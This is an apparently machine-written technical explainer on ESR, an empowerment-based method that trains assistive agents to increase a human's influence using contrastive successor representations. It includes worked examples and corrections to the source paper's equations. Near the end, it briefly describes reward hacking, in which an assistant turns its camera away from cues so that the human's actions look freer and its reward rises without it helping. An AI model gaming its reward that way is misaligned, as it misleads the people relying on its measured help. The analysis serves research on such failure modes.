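# Estimating a human's influence over future states with contrastive successor representations

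## Helping someone without knowing their goal

An assistive agent is a robot or program that acts alongside a person to make their task easier. Most assistive agents infer what the person wants, then help bring it about. An empowerment-based assistant skips the inference and acts so that the person's own actions have more effect on what happens next, whatever their goal. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers et al., 2024) introduced Empowerment via Successor Representations (ESR), which estimates that effect with neural networks and uses the estimate as the assistant's reward.

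Suppose a person is hemmed in by heavy blocks and trying to reach a spot, but the assistant helping them does not know which one. If the assistant can push blocks, it might guess the spot and clear a path to it. It might instead push away whatever blocks are trapping the person, which requires no guess about the spot. But it would then need to measure how trapped the person is, which is hard in anything larger than a small, simple environment.

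### The setting

The formal setting is a Markov decision process, a model in which agents act in steps and the next state depends only on the current state and actions. The state $s_t$ at step $t$ includes the positions of the person, the assistant and the blocks. The human chooses an action $a^H_t$ with probabilities $\pi_H(a^H \mid s_t)$, the human's policy. The assistant chooses $a^R_t$ (R for robot) with probabilities $\pi_R(a^R \mid s_t)$. The environment then moves to $s_{t+1}$ with probability $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t)$. A reward function, which the assistant never sees, scores how well things are going for the human. A discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less.

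Hiding the reward from the assistant is realistic, but letting it see the whole state and every action the human takes is less so. Myers and colleagues list access to the human's actions among the main limitations of their approach.

### The case for and against inferring the reward

The usual alternative is an assistance game, in which the human and the assistant share one reward function but only the human knows what it is. The assistant keeps a probability for each candidate goal and updates it as the human acts. Say there are two doors, and the assistant assumes that a person who wants a door steps towards it 80% of the time. It starts at even odds. One step to the left raises the left door's probability to 80%, and a second raises it to 94%. Once the assistant is confident enough, it opens that door.

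This inference depends on the 80% and the list of two goals being right. If the person is walking left to avoid a puddle, the assistant becomes confident in the wrong goal. If the person wants the window, more watching will not help, because the window is not on the list. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, a 2026 paper on assistance games, notes that how the belief shifts depends on the human's entire policy, which determines how likely each action was under each goal. So the assistant needs a decent model of the whole person, but people are hard to model because they act suboptimally, they may not know their own goals, and their preferences change. Myers and colleagues add that an assistant which optimizes a slightly wrong reward can do outright harm.

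*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020), the main forerunner of ESR, shows how inferring a person's goal can fail in a simulated grid with movable blocks. With two candidate goals, one of them correct, an assistant that inferred the goal got the simulated person there every time, in fewer steps than the paper's own goal-free method. When the true goal was missing from the list and the person started boxed in at the centre, success dropped to 55%. The assistant would push a block on top of the true goal. The person then waited next to it, which gave the assistant no new evidence, so both were stuck permanently.

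Inference can work with far more than a handful of possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built an assistance game inside a version of the block-building game Minecraft, where the human wants a particular house and there are more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. Their assistant uses a neural network to predict the human's actions and the rewards, then searches ahead through possible moves. With the assistant's help, a simulated builder needed 158 place and break actions instead of 200, and the finished share of the house rose from about 71% to 80%. Real players also needed significantly fewer actions when it helped them.

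Inference worked there because the goals had structure. Houses resemble one another, and an assistant can dig a foundation while knowing very little about the roof. Laidlaw and colleagues also had a dataset of houses to draw goals from, and they put considerable work into modelling human players. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm, without the separate prediction step, barely helped the builder. The choice between the two approaches therefore seems to depend less on the number of goals than on whether the designer can describe the goals and the person well enough. Where that is possible, inference has an advantage because the assistant can work towards the particular thing the person wants.

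Even a robot that guesses the person's goal correctly must still choose how to help. Du and colleagues imagine someone trying to get down a hallway blocked by heavy objects. A robot that knows the destination could clear the way or carry the person. A robot that tries to increase the effect of the person's own actions has a reason to prefer clearing the way.

### Influence in bits

To turn "effect of the person's actions" into a number, these methods use information theory. The entropy of a random variable $X$ measures how uncertain its value is:

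$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

Four equally likely outcomes have an entropy of 2 bits, the number of yes-or-no questions it takes to pin one down. Mutual information is the drop in uncertainty about one variable that comes from learning another:

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$$

Here $H(Y \mid X)$ is the average uncertainty about $Y$ that remains once $X$ is known. It is in bits if the logarithms are base 2 and in nats if they are natural, and 1 nat is about 1.44 bits.

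Let $X$ be the person's move and $Y$ the place where the person ends up. Suppose the person picks each of four moves equally often. If blocks stop all four moves, the person always stays put, so there is no uncertainty about the outcome and the influence is 0 bits. If each move reliably leads to a different place, the outcome has 2 bits of entropy before anyone knows the move and none afterwards, so the influence is 2 bits. The influence can also be 0 bits when the outcome is unpredictable. On ice so slick that every move sends the person to one of the four places at random, the outcome still has 2 bits of entropy, but knowing the move removes none of it.

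### What a person could do and what a person does

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, proposed a measure of control that does not depend on how the agent actually behaves. They treated the world as a communication channel: the agent "sends" a sequence of $n$ actions, $A^n_t$, and "receives" whatever its sensors register $n$ steps later, $S_{t+n}$. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel, which is the largest mutual information that any way of choosing the actions could produce:

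$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{p(a^n_t)} I(A^n_t; S_{t+n})$$

Empowerment is zero when the agent has no control over what it senses. *Empowerment — An Introduction* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) shows that when every action has one certain outcome, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. Four reachable states give 2 bits and eight give 3.

Empowerment is a property of the situation because its formula takes a maximum. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes the maximizing behaviour as a way to score the state and does not claim that the human will ever act that way. ESR drops the maximum and targets effective empowerment, which is the mutual information under the policies that the human and the assistant actually follow. The table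 calculates both quantities one step ahead for a person with four moves.

| Situation | Influence as the person actually acts | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| All four moves blocked | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| All open, each chosen equally often | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Two open, two blocked, each chosen equally often | 1.5 bits | 1.58 bits |
| All open, but half the time the person slips to one of the four places at random | 0.45 bits | 0.45 bits |
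| All open, but the person always goes east | 0 bits | 2 bits |

In the third row, the person has three possible outcomes, which are reaching either of two new places or staying put. They stay put half the time because two of the four moves are blocked. Someone maximizing influence would try the blocked moves less often and reach $\log_2 3$, or 1.58 bits. The gap is larger in the last row, where the person has every option but always goes east, so observing the action adds no information about the outcome.

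Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, trace the distinction to earlier work by Philippe Capdepuy and illustrate it with a hiker. A hiker who wants high capacity climbs to the summit, where many trails begin, and stays there, while one who wants high effective empowerment takes different trails down on different occasions. They call capacity "potential empowerment" and warn that researchers sometimes conflate it with effective empowerment.

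Myers and colleagues give two reasons for choosing the realized version. First, an estimator needs only samples of what the two agents already do, and does not have to search for a more powerful policy that nobody follows. Second, they want the assistant to widen the person's influence over states the person has some use for, and the person's current behaviour is the available evidence about which states those are. The drawback is that three usable exits add nothing to the score in the last row of the table.

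### The formula

ESR compares the human's present action with a discounted future state $s^+$, which can be more than one step ahead. This is the state after a random number of steps $K$, which is chosen by moving forward one step at a time and stopping after each with probability $1-\gamma$. $K$ therefore follows a geometric distribution, $\mathrm{Geom}(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the chance of stopping after one step is 10%, after two steps 9%, and after three about 8%, and the average is ten steps. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.99 raises the average to a hundred. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) counts from one step ahead, as above, while *The Geometry of Empowerment* counts from zero, so its "future" state has a $1-\gamma$ chance of being the present one.

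The influence of the human's action at step $t$ is then

$$I(a^H_t; s^+ \mid s_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P(s_{t+K} \mid s_t, a^H_t)}{P(s_{t+K} \mid s_t)}\right]$$

The numerator is the probability of the state that occurred, given the present state and the human's action. The denominator is the probability of that state given only the present state, averaged over the actions the human might have taken. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over many runs. With four open moves and a one-step horizon, the person's next position has probability 1 if the move is known and 1/4 if it isn't. The ratio is 4, and its base-2 logarithm is 2 bits, as before.

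Effective empowerment adds these terms up over time:

$$\mathcal{E}(\pi_H, \pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, I(a^H_t; s^+ \mid s_t)\right]$$

The discount factor now appears in two places. In $s^+$ it sets how far ahead an action's effects count, and in the sum it sets how much the human's influence at later steps counts now. The sum is needed because help often takes several moves. Suppose the human is boxed in and the assistant needs three steps to make a gap, after which the human has 2 bits of influence at every step. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the total is $0.9^3 \times 2/(1-0.9)$, about 14.6 bits, compared with 0 if the assistant leaves the human boxed in. An assistant that considered only the present term would gain nothing from the first move.

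In Klyubin and colleagues' 2005 definition, the agent chooses a whole sequence of actions, whereas each term in ESR's sum concerns a single action, and the two policies determine everything after it. A step to the left counts for little if later moves soon undo it, but a step through a door that then locks counts for a lot. Mutual information is also symmetric, as Klyubin and colleagues point out, so it doesn't measure cause, while capacity assumes complete control over the input. A person with a lasting aim who steps east now will probably step east again, so the first step predicts the eventual position partly because it causes it and partly because it reveals the aim, and effective empowerment counts both.

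### Successor representations

Both probabilities in the ratio concern where things end up after a random number of steps, and reinforcement learning has had an object for this since Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, argued that a good representation should treat two states as similar when similar states tend to follow them. The successor representation describes a state $s$ by its expected number of discounted future visits to every state $\tilde{s}$:

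$$M^\pi(s,\tilde{s}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, \mathbf{1}(s_{t+1}=\tilde{s}) \;\Big|\; s_0 = s\right]$$

The term $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ equals 1 when the agent is in $\tilde{s}$ at that step and 0 otherwise. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a maze in which an agent wandering at random has a value of 5.97 for a nearby cell and 0.16 for a distant one. A second version fixes the first action as well as the starting state. Multiplying either version by $1-\gamma$ gives the probabilities of the discounted future state, which sum to 1. The numerator in ESR's ratio is therefore a successor representation that includes the human's action, and the denominator is one that leaves it out. The superscript $\pi$ indicates that the entries hold for particular policies, so they go out of date when the assistant starts to behave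 differently.

### Why exact methods run out

In a small world one can store $M^\pi$ as a table with a row and a column for every state, but the table grows quickly as objects are added. A five-by-five grid with one person and two identical blocks has 6,900 possible arrangements. With ten blocks it has about 49 million, and the table needs about $2.4 \times 10^{15}$ entries. If the state is a camera image, the exact same state may never occur twice.

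Capacity is even harder to compute because it requires a search over behaviours. The standard tool, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, starts with all action sequences equally likely, gives more weight to those whose outcomes differ most from the average, and repeats until the weights stop changing. It needs the outcome probabilities for every sequence. In the maze that Salge and colleagues describe, an agent can move in four directions or stay still, so there are $5^n$ sequences of length $n$, which is 3,125 for five steps and almost ten million for ten.

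Random rollouts avoid the need for a full list by simulating many possible futures from the present state and checking how varied they are. But the number of possible trajectories grows exponentially with their length, so a fixed number of simulations covers a smaller share of them as they get longer. Du and colleagues note that counting distinct end states is meaningless in continuous spaces, so they use the spread of the end states as a proxy. Rollouts also need a simulator. This can be a learned dynamics model, a network that predicts the next state from the current one, but in this setting it has to predict the human as well as the physics. Small errors can also accumulate, because each prediction becomes the input to the next. Carvalho and colleagues attribute the limited success of such models outside games like chess and Go to the difficulty of learning a good model and planning with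 it in complex state spaces.

### Learning by comparison

Contrastive learning can estimate the ratio without a table or a simulator. A network is given a situation $x$ from a record of past behaviour, along with the state that really followed it some steps later, mixed with states that followed other situations. It is trained to pick out the real one. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a candidate $y$ is the true successor of $x$ is proportional to $P(y \mid x)/P(y)$, which is how likely $y$ is after $x$ relative to how common $y$ is in general. A network that does this task as well as possible must therefore have learned the logarithm of that ratio, up to a constant, even though it never generates a future state or assigns one an absolute probability. InfoNCE, the training objective that ESR uses, is a version of this task. Training once with the human's action included in $x$ and once without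 it gives two estimates, and subtracting one from the other cancels $P(y)$ and leaves an estimate of the log ratio inside effective empowerment. The quality of the estimate is limited by the record, which contains no examples of futures that the two agents never produced.

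## How the ESR estimator works

ESR makes this comparison with three neural networks. Each one turns its input into a vector, which is a list of numbers. In the gridworld experiments of *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, the vectors have 100 entries.

- $\phi(s, a^R, a^H)$ takes the present state, the assistant's action and the human's action.
- $\phi'(s, a^R)$ takes the present state and the assistant's action, but not the human's.
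- $\psi(s^+)$ takes a later state.

ESR scores how well a later state fits a situation by taking the inner product of their vectors (multiplying matching entries and adding the results). Each later state gets one score from $\phi$ and another from $\phi'$. If the human's action made that state more likely, the score from $\phi$ should be higher, and ESR measures influence by the gap between the two scores.

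The networks are fairly ordinary. The gridworld version has two convolutional layers, the kind common in image recognition, and two fully connected layers. The Overcooked version has three convolutional layers and four fully connected ones. The state enters as a stack of grids, and each agent's action enters as extra grids, one per possible action. With six possible actions, the grid for the chosen action is all ones and the other five are all zeros.

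$\phi$ and $\psi$ come from contrastive reinforcement learning, a method for training an agent to reach goals. *Three Steps at a Time* (2026) describes the usual set-up, in which one network encodes a state and an action, another encodes a goal, and the inner product of the two encodings is a score for how well the action serves the goal. The agent can rank its possible actions by this score because its exponential is proportional to a Q-value, the total discounted reward that an agent can expect after an action, when the only reward is for being at the goal. ESR uses the same method to score the human's actions, which the assistant does not choose. The score with $\phi$ measures how well the human's action serves as a step towards the state that later came about, and the score with $\phi'$ measures the same for the situation without knowledge of that action.

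### Matching situations to futures

ESR trains on records of the human and the assistant acting together. To make one training example, it picks a step $t$ from a record, draws a number of steps $K$ from the geometric distribution, and pairs the situation at $t$ with the state at $t+K$. A batch contains $N$ such pairs.

ESR then scores every situation in the batch against every later state in it, which gives an $N \times N$ table. The true pairs lie on the diagonal. Every other entry pairs a situation with a future that followed a different situation, so ESR gets mismatched pairs without collecting extra data. It builds one table for $\phi$ and another for $\phi'$.

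Write $x_i$ for the vector of the $i$-th situation and $y_i$ for the vector of the state that followed it. The symmetrized InfoNCE objective for one table is

$$\mathcal{L}_c = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{x_i^\top y_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{x_i^\top y_j}} + \log\frac{e^{x_i^\top y_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{x_j^\top y_i}}\right]$$

The fraction on the left, computed from row $i$, is the probability the network assigns to the future that actually followed situation $i$, out of the $N$ futures in the batch. The fraction on the right, computed from column $i$, is the probability it assigns to the situation that actually came before future $i$, out of the $N$ situations. Training pushes both log probabilities up towards zero. With 256 pairs in a batch, a network that assigns equal probability to every option gets $-\ln 256$, about $-5.5$, for each.

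ESR adds up the objectives for the two tables and trains all three networks together, with both tables using the same $\psi$.

### Why the loss runs in both directions

Training a network on the row question alone would teach it to recognize futures, but its scores would not work as a reward.

Suppose the scores in one row are 2, 0 and −1, and the true future is the one with a score of 2. Turned into probabilities, this row gives the true future 84%. Now add 5 to everything, so the scores are 7, 5 and 4. The true future still gets 84%, because only differences within the row matter. So the best possible score under the row question is

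$$f(x,y) = \ln\frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y)} + c(x)$$

where $c(x)$ can be any number at all and can differ from one situation to the next.

The column question removes that freedom. If one situation's scores all go up by 5, then in every column that situation looks about 148 times more likely than before to have come first, and the network's answers get worse. The column question alone leaves an arbitrary number $d(y)$ in the scores for each later state, but the row question doesn't allow these numbers to differ between states. A score that is optimal for both questions must have $c(x) = d(y)$ for every situation $x$ and future $y$. Since $c$ depends only on $x$ and $d$ only on $y$, both must equal the same constant. *Learning Temporal Distances* (Myers, Zheng et al., 2024) gives this result for large batches, with a single free constant $C$ in the optimal score.

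For ESR's two tables, the optimal scores are therefore

$$\phi(s,a^R,a^H)^\top\psi(g) = \ln\frac{P(s^+=g \mid s,a^R,a^H)}{C_1\,P(s^+=g)}$$

$$\phi'(s,a^R)^\top\psi(g) = \ln\frac{P(s^+=g \mid s,a^R)}{C_2\,P(s^+=g)}$$

Here $g$ is a particular later state and $P(s^+=g)$ is how common it is among all the later states in the data.

Training on the row question alone can reward the wrong choice. Suppose an assistant can lead a person into either of two rooms. In the first, the person's influence is 0.37 nats and the leftover offsets are zero. In the second, every door is locked and the person has no influence, but the offsets in the two scores differ by 0.5, so this room earns the higher reward. More training would not necessarily fix this, because the offsets do not affect how well the scores answer the row question.

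One can also keep a one-directional loss and subtract the offset $c(x)$ afterwards. The ratio $P(y \mid x)/P(y)$ averages to 1 over futures drawn from the general pool, so $c(x)$ equals the logarithm of the average of $e^{f(x,y)}$ over that pool. Estimating this average requires scoring each situation against a large sample of futures every time.

Ji and colleagues take this route in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, where an agent increases its own capacity rather than a human's realized influence. Their network must identify which "skill", a way of behaving labelled by a random vector, led from one state to another. Its offset depends on the two states, and they estimate it by comparing the true skill with 1,023 random ones. They leave the offset in the reward for the first 30% of training, phase in the subtraction over the next 50%, and subtract it in full for the last 20%.

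In Craftax-Classic, a survival game with 22 achievements such as collecting wood, Ji and colleagues' agent reached seven or eight achievements per episode with this schedule. It reached more than nine when they never subtracted the offset, and far fewer when they subtracted it from the start. An offset therefore does not always make behaviour worse, and Ji and colleagues think the uncorrected reward encourages exploration. But without the subtraction, the agent's learned values were no longer estimates of empowerment. ESR's assistant has no other source of reward, so it matters more that the number it maximizes measures the human's influence.

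### Subtracting one score from the other

Both optimal scores contain $P(s^+=g)$ in the denominator. Taking the difference cancels it:

$$\left(\phi(s,a^R,a^H)-\phi'(s,a^R)\right)^\top\psi(g) = \ln\frac{P(s^+=g \mid s,a^R,a^H)}{P(s^+=g \mid s,a^R)} + \ln\frac{C_2}{C_1}$$

The remainder is a constant plus a log ratio that measures how much more likely the human's action made the state that actually followed. The average of this log ratio over many situations and the states that followed them is the mutual information between the human's action and the later state.

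$\phi$ includes the human's action, but its score is high whenever the future is distinctive and easy to predict, whatever the reason. The estimator therefore subtracts the score from $\phi'$, which leaves the action out. Suppose the human and the assistant are both stuck, the state never changes again, and this state makes up 1% of the later states in the data. $\phi$ gives it a score of $\ln(1/0.01)$, or 4.6 nats, ignoring the constant. An assistant rewarded with this score would do very well by getting them both stuck. $\phi'$ also gives 4.6 nats, because the present state predicts the future just as well without the human's action, so the difference is zero.

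This is the chain rule for mutual information, which splits what the whole situation reveals about the future into two parts:

$$I(s,a^R,a^H; s^+) = I(s,a^R; s^+) + I(a^H; s^+ \mid s,a^R)$$

ESR subtracts the part that comes from the state and the assistant, and keeps the part that comes from the human.

Myers and colleagues say that the remaining constant, $\ln(C_2/C_1)$, does not affect which assistant policy is best, because it adds the same amount to every reward. That is true if the episodes all have the same length or never end. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a constant of 0.1 per step adds 1.0 to the discounted return of an endless episode, whatever the assistant does, but only 0.41 to that of an episode that stops after five steps. If reaching the goal ends the episode, a positive constant therefore gives the assistant a small reason to delay, and a negative constant gives it a small reason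 to hurry.

### The assistant's action in both networks

The formula for effective empowerment compares $P(s^+ \mid s, a^H)$ with $P(s^+ \mid s)$. Neither probability includes the assistant's present action, $a^R$, but ESR's networks include it in both. Myers and colleagues drop $a^R$ partway through their derivation, which makes the formula and ESR's estimate look identical, although they can differ.

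In a simple example, the human and the assistant each control one of a light's two switches. Flipping either switch alone changes the light, and flipping both leaves it as it was. Each of them flips their switch at random half the time, independently of the other. The human's action alone gives no information about whether the light changed, so the formula for effective empowerment gives 0 bits one step ahead. ESR's version gives 1 bit because it also takes the assistant's action as known, and the two actions together determine whether the light changed.

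ESR's version is at least as large as the other, provided that the human and the assistant choose their actions independently given the state, as they do here. The two are equal when the assistant always takes the same action in a given state. When the assistant acts randomly, ESR's version can include control that the human couldn't have used, as with the light. Myers and colleagues accept this because they think that including the assistant's action makes the estimate less noisy and the matching task easier. In the gridworld, ESR did learn better with the action included.

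### Two actions and two outcomes

As an example, suppose that in some situation the human goes left or right with equal probability. Left leads to outcome A with probability 0.9 and outcome B with probability 0.1, and right reverses these probabilities. Across all later states in the data, including those from other situations, A has a frequency of 0.2 and B has a frequency of 0.1. Assume also that the networks have reached their optimum and that both constants are 1.

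If the human goes left and A follows, $\phi$ gives $\ln(0.9/0.2) = 1.504$. Given only the situation, and not the action, A has a probability of 0.5, so $\phi'$ gives $\ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.916$. The 0.2 cancels when we subtract, leaving $\ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.588$. If A's frequency were 0.01 instead of 0.2, the scores would be 4.500 and 3.912, and the difference would still be 0.588.

| What happens | How often | Score from $\phi$ | Score from $\phi'$ | Difference |
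|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, then A | 45% | 1.504 | 0.916 | 0.588 |
| Left, then B | 5% | 0 | 1.609 | −1.609 |
| Right, then A | 5% | −0.693 | 0.916 | −1.609 |
| Right, then B | 45% | 2.197 | 1.609 | 0.588 |

The average difference, weighted by how often each case happens, is 0.368 nats, or about 0.53 bits. If the outcomes were perfectly reliable, it would be 0.693 nats, or 1 bit.

Single differences can be negative even though mutual information never is. When the human goes left and B follows, the difference is −1.609, because going left made B less likely. Negative values like this one make the differences noisy. Their standard deviation in this example is 0.66, nearly twice the average, so it would take about 320 independent samples to bring the standard error down to a tenth of the average.

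The estimate can also be a small difference between two large scores. In the version where A is rare, a 5% error in the score of 4.5 is about 0.23 nats, a large part of the 0.588 nats that ESR is meant to measure.

### What happens when the human is predictable

If the environment stays the same but the human goes left 99% of the time, the probability of A in this situation is 0.892 before the action is known. Knowing that the human went left raises it only to 0.9, so left followed by A now scores 0.009 instead of 0.588. Right followed by B is still informative, with a score of 2.12, but the human rarely goes right, so the average falls to about 0.017 nats.

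| How often the human goes left | Average influence | Influence if outcomes were perfectly reliable |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.368 nats | 0.693 nats |
| 90% | 0.146 nats | 0.325 nats |
| 99% | 0.017 nats | 0.056 nats |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

The right-hand column is the entropy of the human's action. The estimate cannot exceed this entropy, because an action cannot carry more information about the future than it contains. When the human is fully predictable, the extra input to $\phi$ adds no information, so both networks learn the same probabilities and their difference is zero apart from the constant. The difference stays zero even if the assistant clears every obstacle in the room, as long as the human remains just as predictable, so the reward gives the assistant nothing to learn from.

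"Predictable" here means predictable from the state. Suppose a person always takes the only shortest path to a goal, and the goal changes from episode to episode. If the state includes the goal, the state determines every move, and the person's influence is zero. If the state omits the goal, the person's moves from the same state vary across episodes, and the influence is positive. So a designer can change the influence ESR measures by adding or removing a state variable, even if the person's behavior and abilities stay the same.

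The ceiling also affects what the assistant learns to do. The assistant can raise its reward by making outcomes more reliable, which is the intended effect. It can also do so by steering towards states in which the human's choices are more evenly spread, even if the human doesn't much care about the difference between those choices.

Myers and colleagues picture their objective geometrically, in a way that hides this dependence on habits. Each action leads to its own distribution over later states, which they draw as a point, and the human's behaviour determines the average of these points. They equate the mutual information with the distance from the average to the furthest point. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

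When the human goes left and right equally often, both actions lie 0.368 nats from the average and the equation holds. When the human goes left 99% of the time, the distance for going right is 1.69 nats, about a hundred times the true mutual information of 0.017. In general, the mutual information is the average of the distances, weighted by how often the human takes each action. It equals the largest distance only when the human chooses actions in the way that maximizes influence.

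### Turning the estimate into a reward

ESR gives the assistant this reward at each step:

$$r = \left(\phi(s_t,a^R_t,a^H_t)-\phi'(s_t,a^R_t)\right)^\top\psi(g)$$

Here $g$ has to be a state from later in the same episode, a geometrically distributed number of steps ahead. If $g$ were a random state from the data, the average reward would no longer be the mutual information. ESR therefore cannot compute the reward for a step until later in the episode. Myers and colleagues also derive a formula that averages over $g$ directly, but it needs an extra assumption about $\psi$ and worked less well in their experiments.

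A reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the assistant to maximize the discounted sum of these rewards, which estimates effective empowerment. The algorithm treats the human as part of the environment. It learns to value early steps with no immediate reward, such as starting to move a block, because rewards usually follow them.

Myers and colleagues say in the main text that they use soft actor-critic, but in an appendix they say that all their experiments used soft Q-learning. Soft actor-critic trains one network, the critic, to predict the total discounted reward that will follow an action, and another, the actor, to favour actions with high predicted reward. Soft Q-learning has no separate actor and instead picks actions with probabilities that rise exponentially with their predicted total reward. Both algorithms are "soft" because they add a bonus for varied actions, which keeps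 the assistant trying alternatives. ESR's reward can be used with either.

### The training loop

The whole procedure alternates between learning to measure influence and learning to increase it.

1. Start with random networks $\phi$, $\phi'$ and $\psi$, a random assistant policy, and an empty replay buffer, which is a store of past experience.
2. Let the human and the assistant act together for an episode. Store every state and both agents' actions in the buffer.
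3. Draw a batch of situations from the buffer. Pair each one with the state that followed it $K$ steps later, with a fresh random $K$ for each.
4. Update $\phi$, $\phi'$ and $\psi$ to increase the symmetrized InfoNCE objective on both tables.
5. Use the updated networks to compute the reward $r$ for steps in the buffer.
6. Update the assistant's policy with soft actor-critic or soft Q-learning on those rewards.
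7. Go back to step 2 until the policy stops changing, then return it.

The steps depend on one another because step 6 changes the behaviour that the networks' estimates describe. Once the assistant learns to clear a doorway, futures on the far side become common, and the networks have to learn about them from new episodes. Until the assistant happens to move the block out of the doorway, the reward doesn't guide it towards those futures.

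Step 2 also requires someone, or something, to act according to the human's policy in every episode of training, although ESR doesn't need that policy's probabilities. Myers and colleagues list this trial-and-error learning as a limitation, and they used simulated humans in all their experiments. Once trained, the assistant's policy uses only the current state to choose an action, so the three contrastive networks are no longer needed unless training continues.

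### Slips in the published equations

The ESR equations in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* contain several misprints, which appear in both the preprint and the NeurIPS version. A reader can correct most of them using the definitions of the three networks.

| Place in the paper | As printed | As the definitions require |
|---|---|---|
| Reward equation | $\phi$ in both terms | $\phi'$ in the term without the human's action |
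| Subtraction of the two scores | The later state $s_{t+K}$ as the input to $\phi$ | The present state $s_t$ |
| List of networks in the algorithm | $\psi(s, a^T)$ | $\phi'(s, a^R)$ |
| Training objective | No assistant's action in either network | $a^R$ in both $\phi$ and $\phi'$ |

The misprint in the reward equation could do the most harm. If a programmer used $\phi$ in both terms and blanked out the human's action in one, that term would come from a network that was never trained to match futures without the action, and its output would not be the log ratio that the derivation needs. The reward line in the algorithm has the correct $\phi'$. The algorithm does not specify where $g$ comes from, but the appendix that derives the averaged reward takes the average over states that follow the current state and both actions, which fits the derivation above.

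### What the assistant has to observe

ESR needs a record of the human's actions and what happened next. Actions are easy to record in a simulation or a computer game, where each one is a key press, but harder in a kitchen, where an assistant with a camera would have to decide when one action stops and another starts.

To measure control, the assistant needs evidence of the person's action that doesn't come from the outcome, such as a joystick signal or the direction in which the person steps before sliding. If the assistant instead infers the action from its result, it records that the person chose to go east whenever the person moved east. On the slick ice described earlier, the true influence is 0 bits, but treating each slide as a choice makes the "action" predict the next position perfectly, so the ESR estimate is 2 bits. Inferring actions from results would also miss an attempt to push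 against a wall, because nothing moved.

ESR also assumes that the human and the assistant share one state space, with no separate observations for each. Myers and colleagues warn that an assistant that can restrict its own observations might exploit this to earn reward without helping, a form of reward hacking.

Suppose a person faces two doors, each with a lamp above it. Exactly one lamp is lit at a time, each lamp is lit half the time, and the person always walks to the lit door. An assistant that can see the lamps can predict where the person will go, so the person's action adds no information and the estimated influence is zero. If the assistant turns its camera away from the lamps but keeps the person and the doors in view, the same walk looks like a free choice, and the estimate rises to as much as 1 bit.

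## Does more influence mean more reward?

ESR rewards the assistant for increasing a person's influence, which only makes sense if people with more influence tend to get more of what they want. Myers and colleagues support this with two theoretical claims. They describe influence geometrically, as the size of the set of futures a person can bring about, which is true of capacity but not of the quantity ESR estimates. They also claim, in Theorem 3.1, that a person's influence sets a minimum for their average reward, but the theorem fails in a simple example.

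### The size of the set of futures

Myers and colleagues represent each human action as a point, and mutual information as the distance from the average point to the furthest one. Mixing the actions in different proportions fills in the shape between the points, so an assistant that increases the human's influence makes the shape bigger.

The geometric picture is misleading when the human is predictable. In the earlier two-action example, suppose the human goes left 99% of the time and the assistant opens a new room, so that going right always leads somewhere the human could not otherwise reach. The furthest distance rises from 1.69 to 4.61 nats, but the mutual information rises only from 0.017 to 0.056. ESR's reward for opening the room is therefore much smaller than this picture suggests.

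The picture comes from *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021), which is about agents that learn a set of skills without any reward. A learning algorithm that can choose how often to use each skill maximizes mutual information by using only the skills whose futures are furthest from the average. Those skills are all equally far from it, so the average distance equals the largest. The human in ESR does not choose actions to maximize mutual information, so the two distances usually differ.

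Ji and colleagues give the correct version in *The Geometry of Empowerment*. Capacity is the radius of the smallest ball that contains every future the agent can reach:

$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{pot}}(s) = \min_{q}\,\max_{p}\, D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)$$

Here $p$ ranges over the reachable distributions of later states, $q$ ranges over possible centres, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In the two-action example, the best centre is the even mixture, and the radius is 0.368 nats regardless of the human's habits.

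A state with high capacity is central in this geometry, but it may not be in the middle of the room. In one of Ji and colleagues' grids, a key at the end of a hallway opens areas that are otherwise closed. An agent that seeks high capacity fetches the key and then goes to the middle. An ESR assistant would gain from handing a person the key only if the person then used it.

### What the theorem promises

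Theorem 3.1 states that

$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}_\gamma(\pi_H,\pi_R)} \;\le\; \frac{\beta}{e}\,\mathcal{J}$$

where $\mathcal{E}_\gamma$ is effective empowerment in nats, $\mathcal{J}$ is the human's discounted reward averaged over possible goals and starting states, and $e$ is about 2.718. Rearranged, it says that the average reward is at least $e\sqrt{\mathcal{E}_\gamma}/\beta$. With $\beta = 1$, an effective empowerment of 0.05 nats would guarantee an average reward of about 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1.

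The theorem has four assumptions:

- The human is Boltzmann-rational, which means that the probability of an action is proportional to $e^{\beta Q}$, where $Q$ is the discounted reward the human can expect after taking it. At $\beta = 0$ the human acts at random. If one action is worth 1 and the other 0, the human picks the better one 73% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and 99% of the time at $\beta = 5$.
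- The human's goal is a random division of a fixed amount of reward among all the states, with every division equally likely.
- The human and the assistant can reach every state.
- The discount factor $\gamma$ is "sufficiently large", so the horizon is long.

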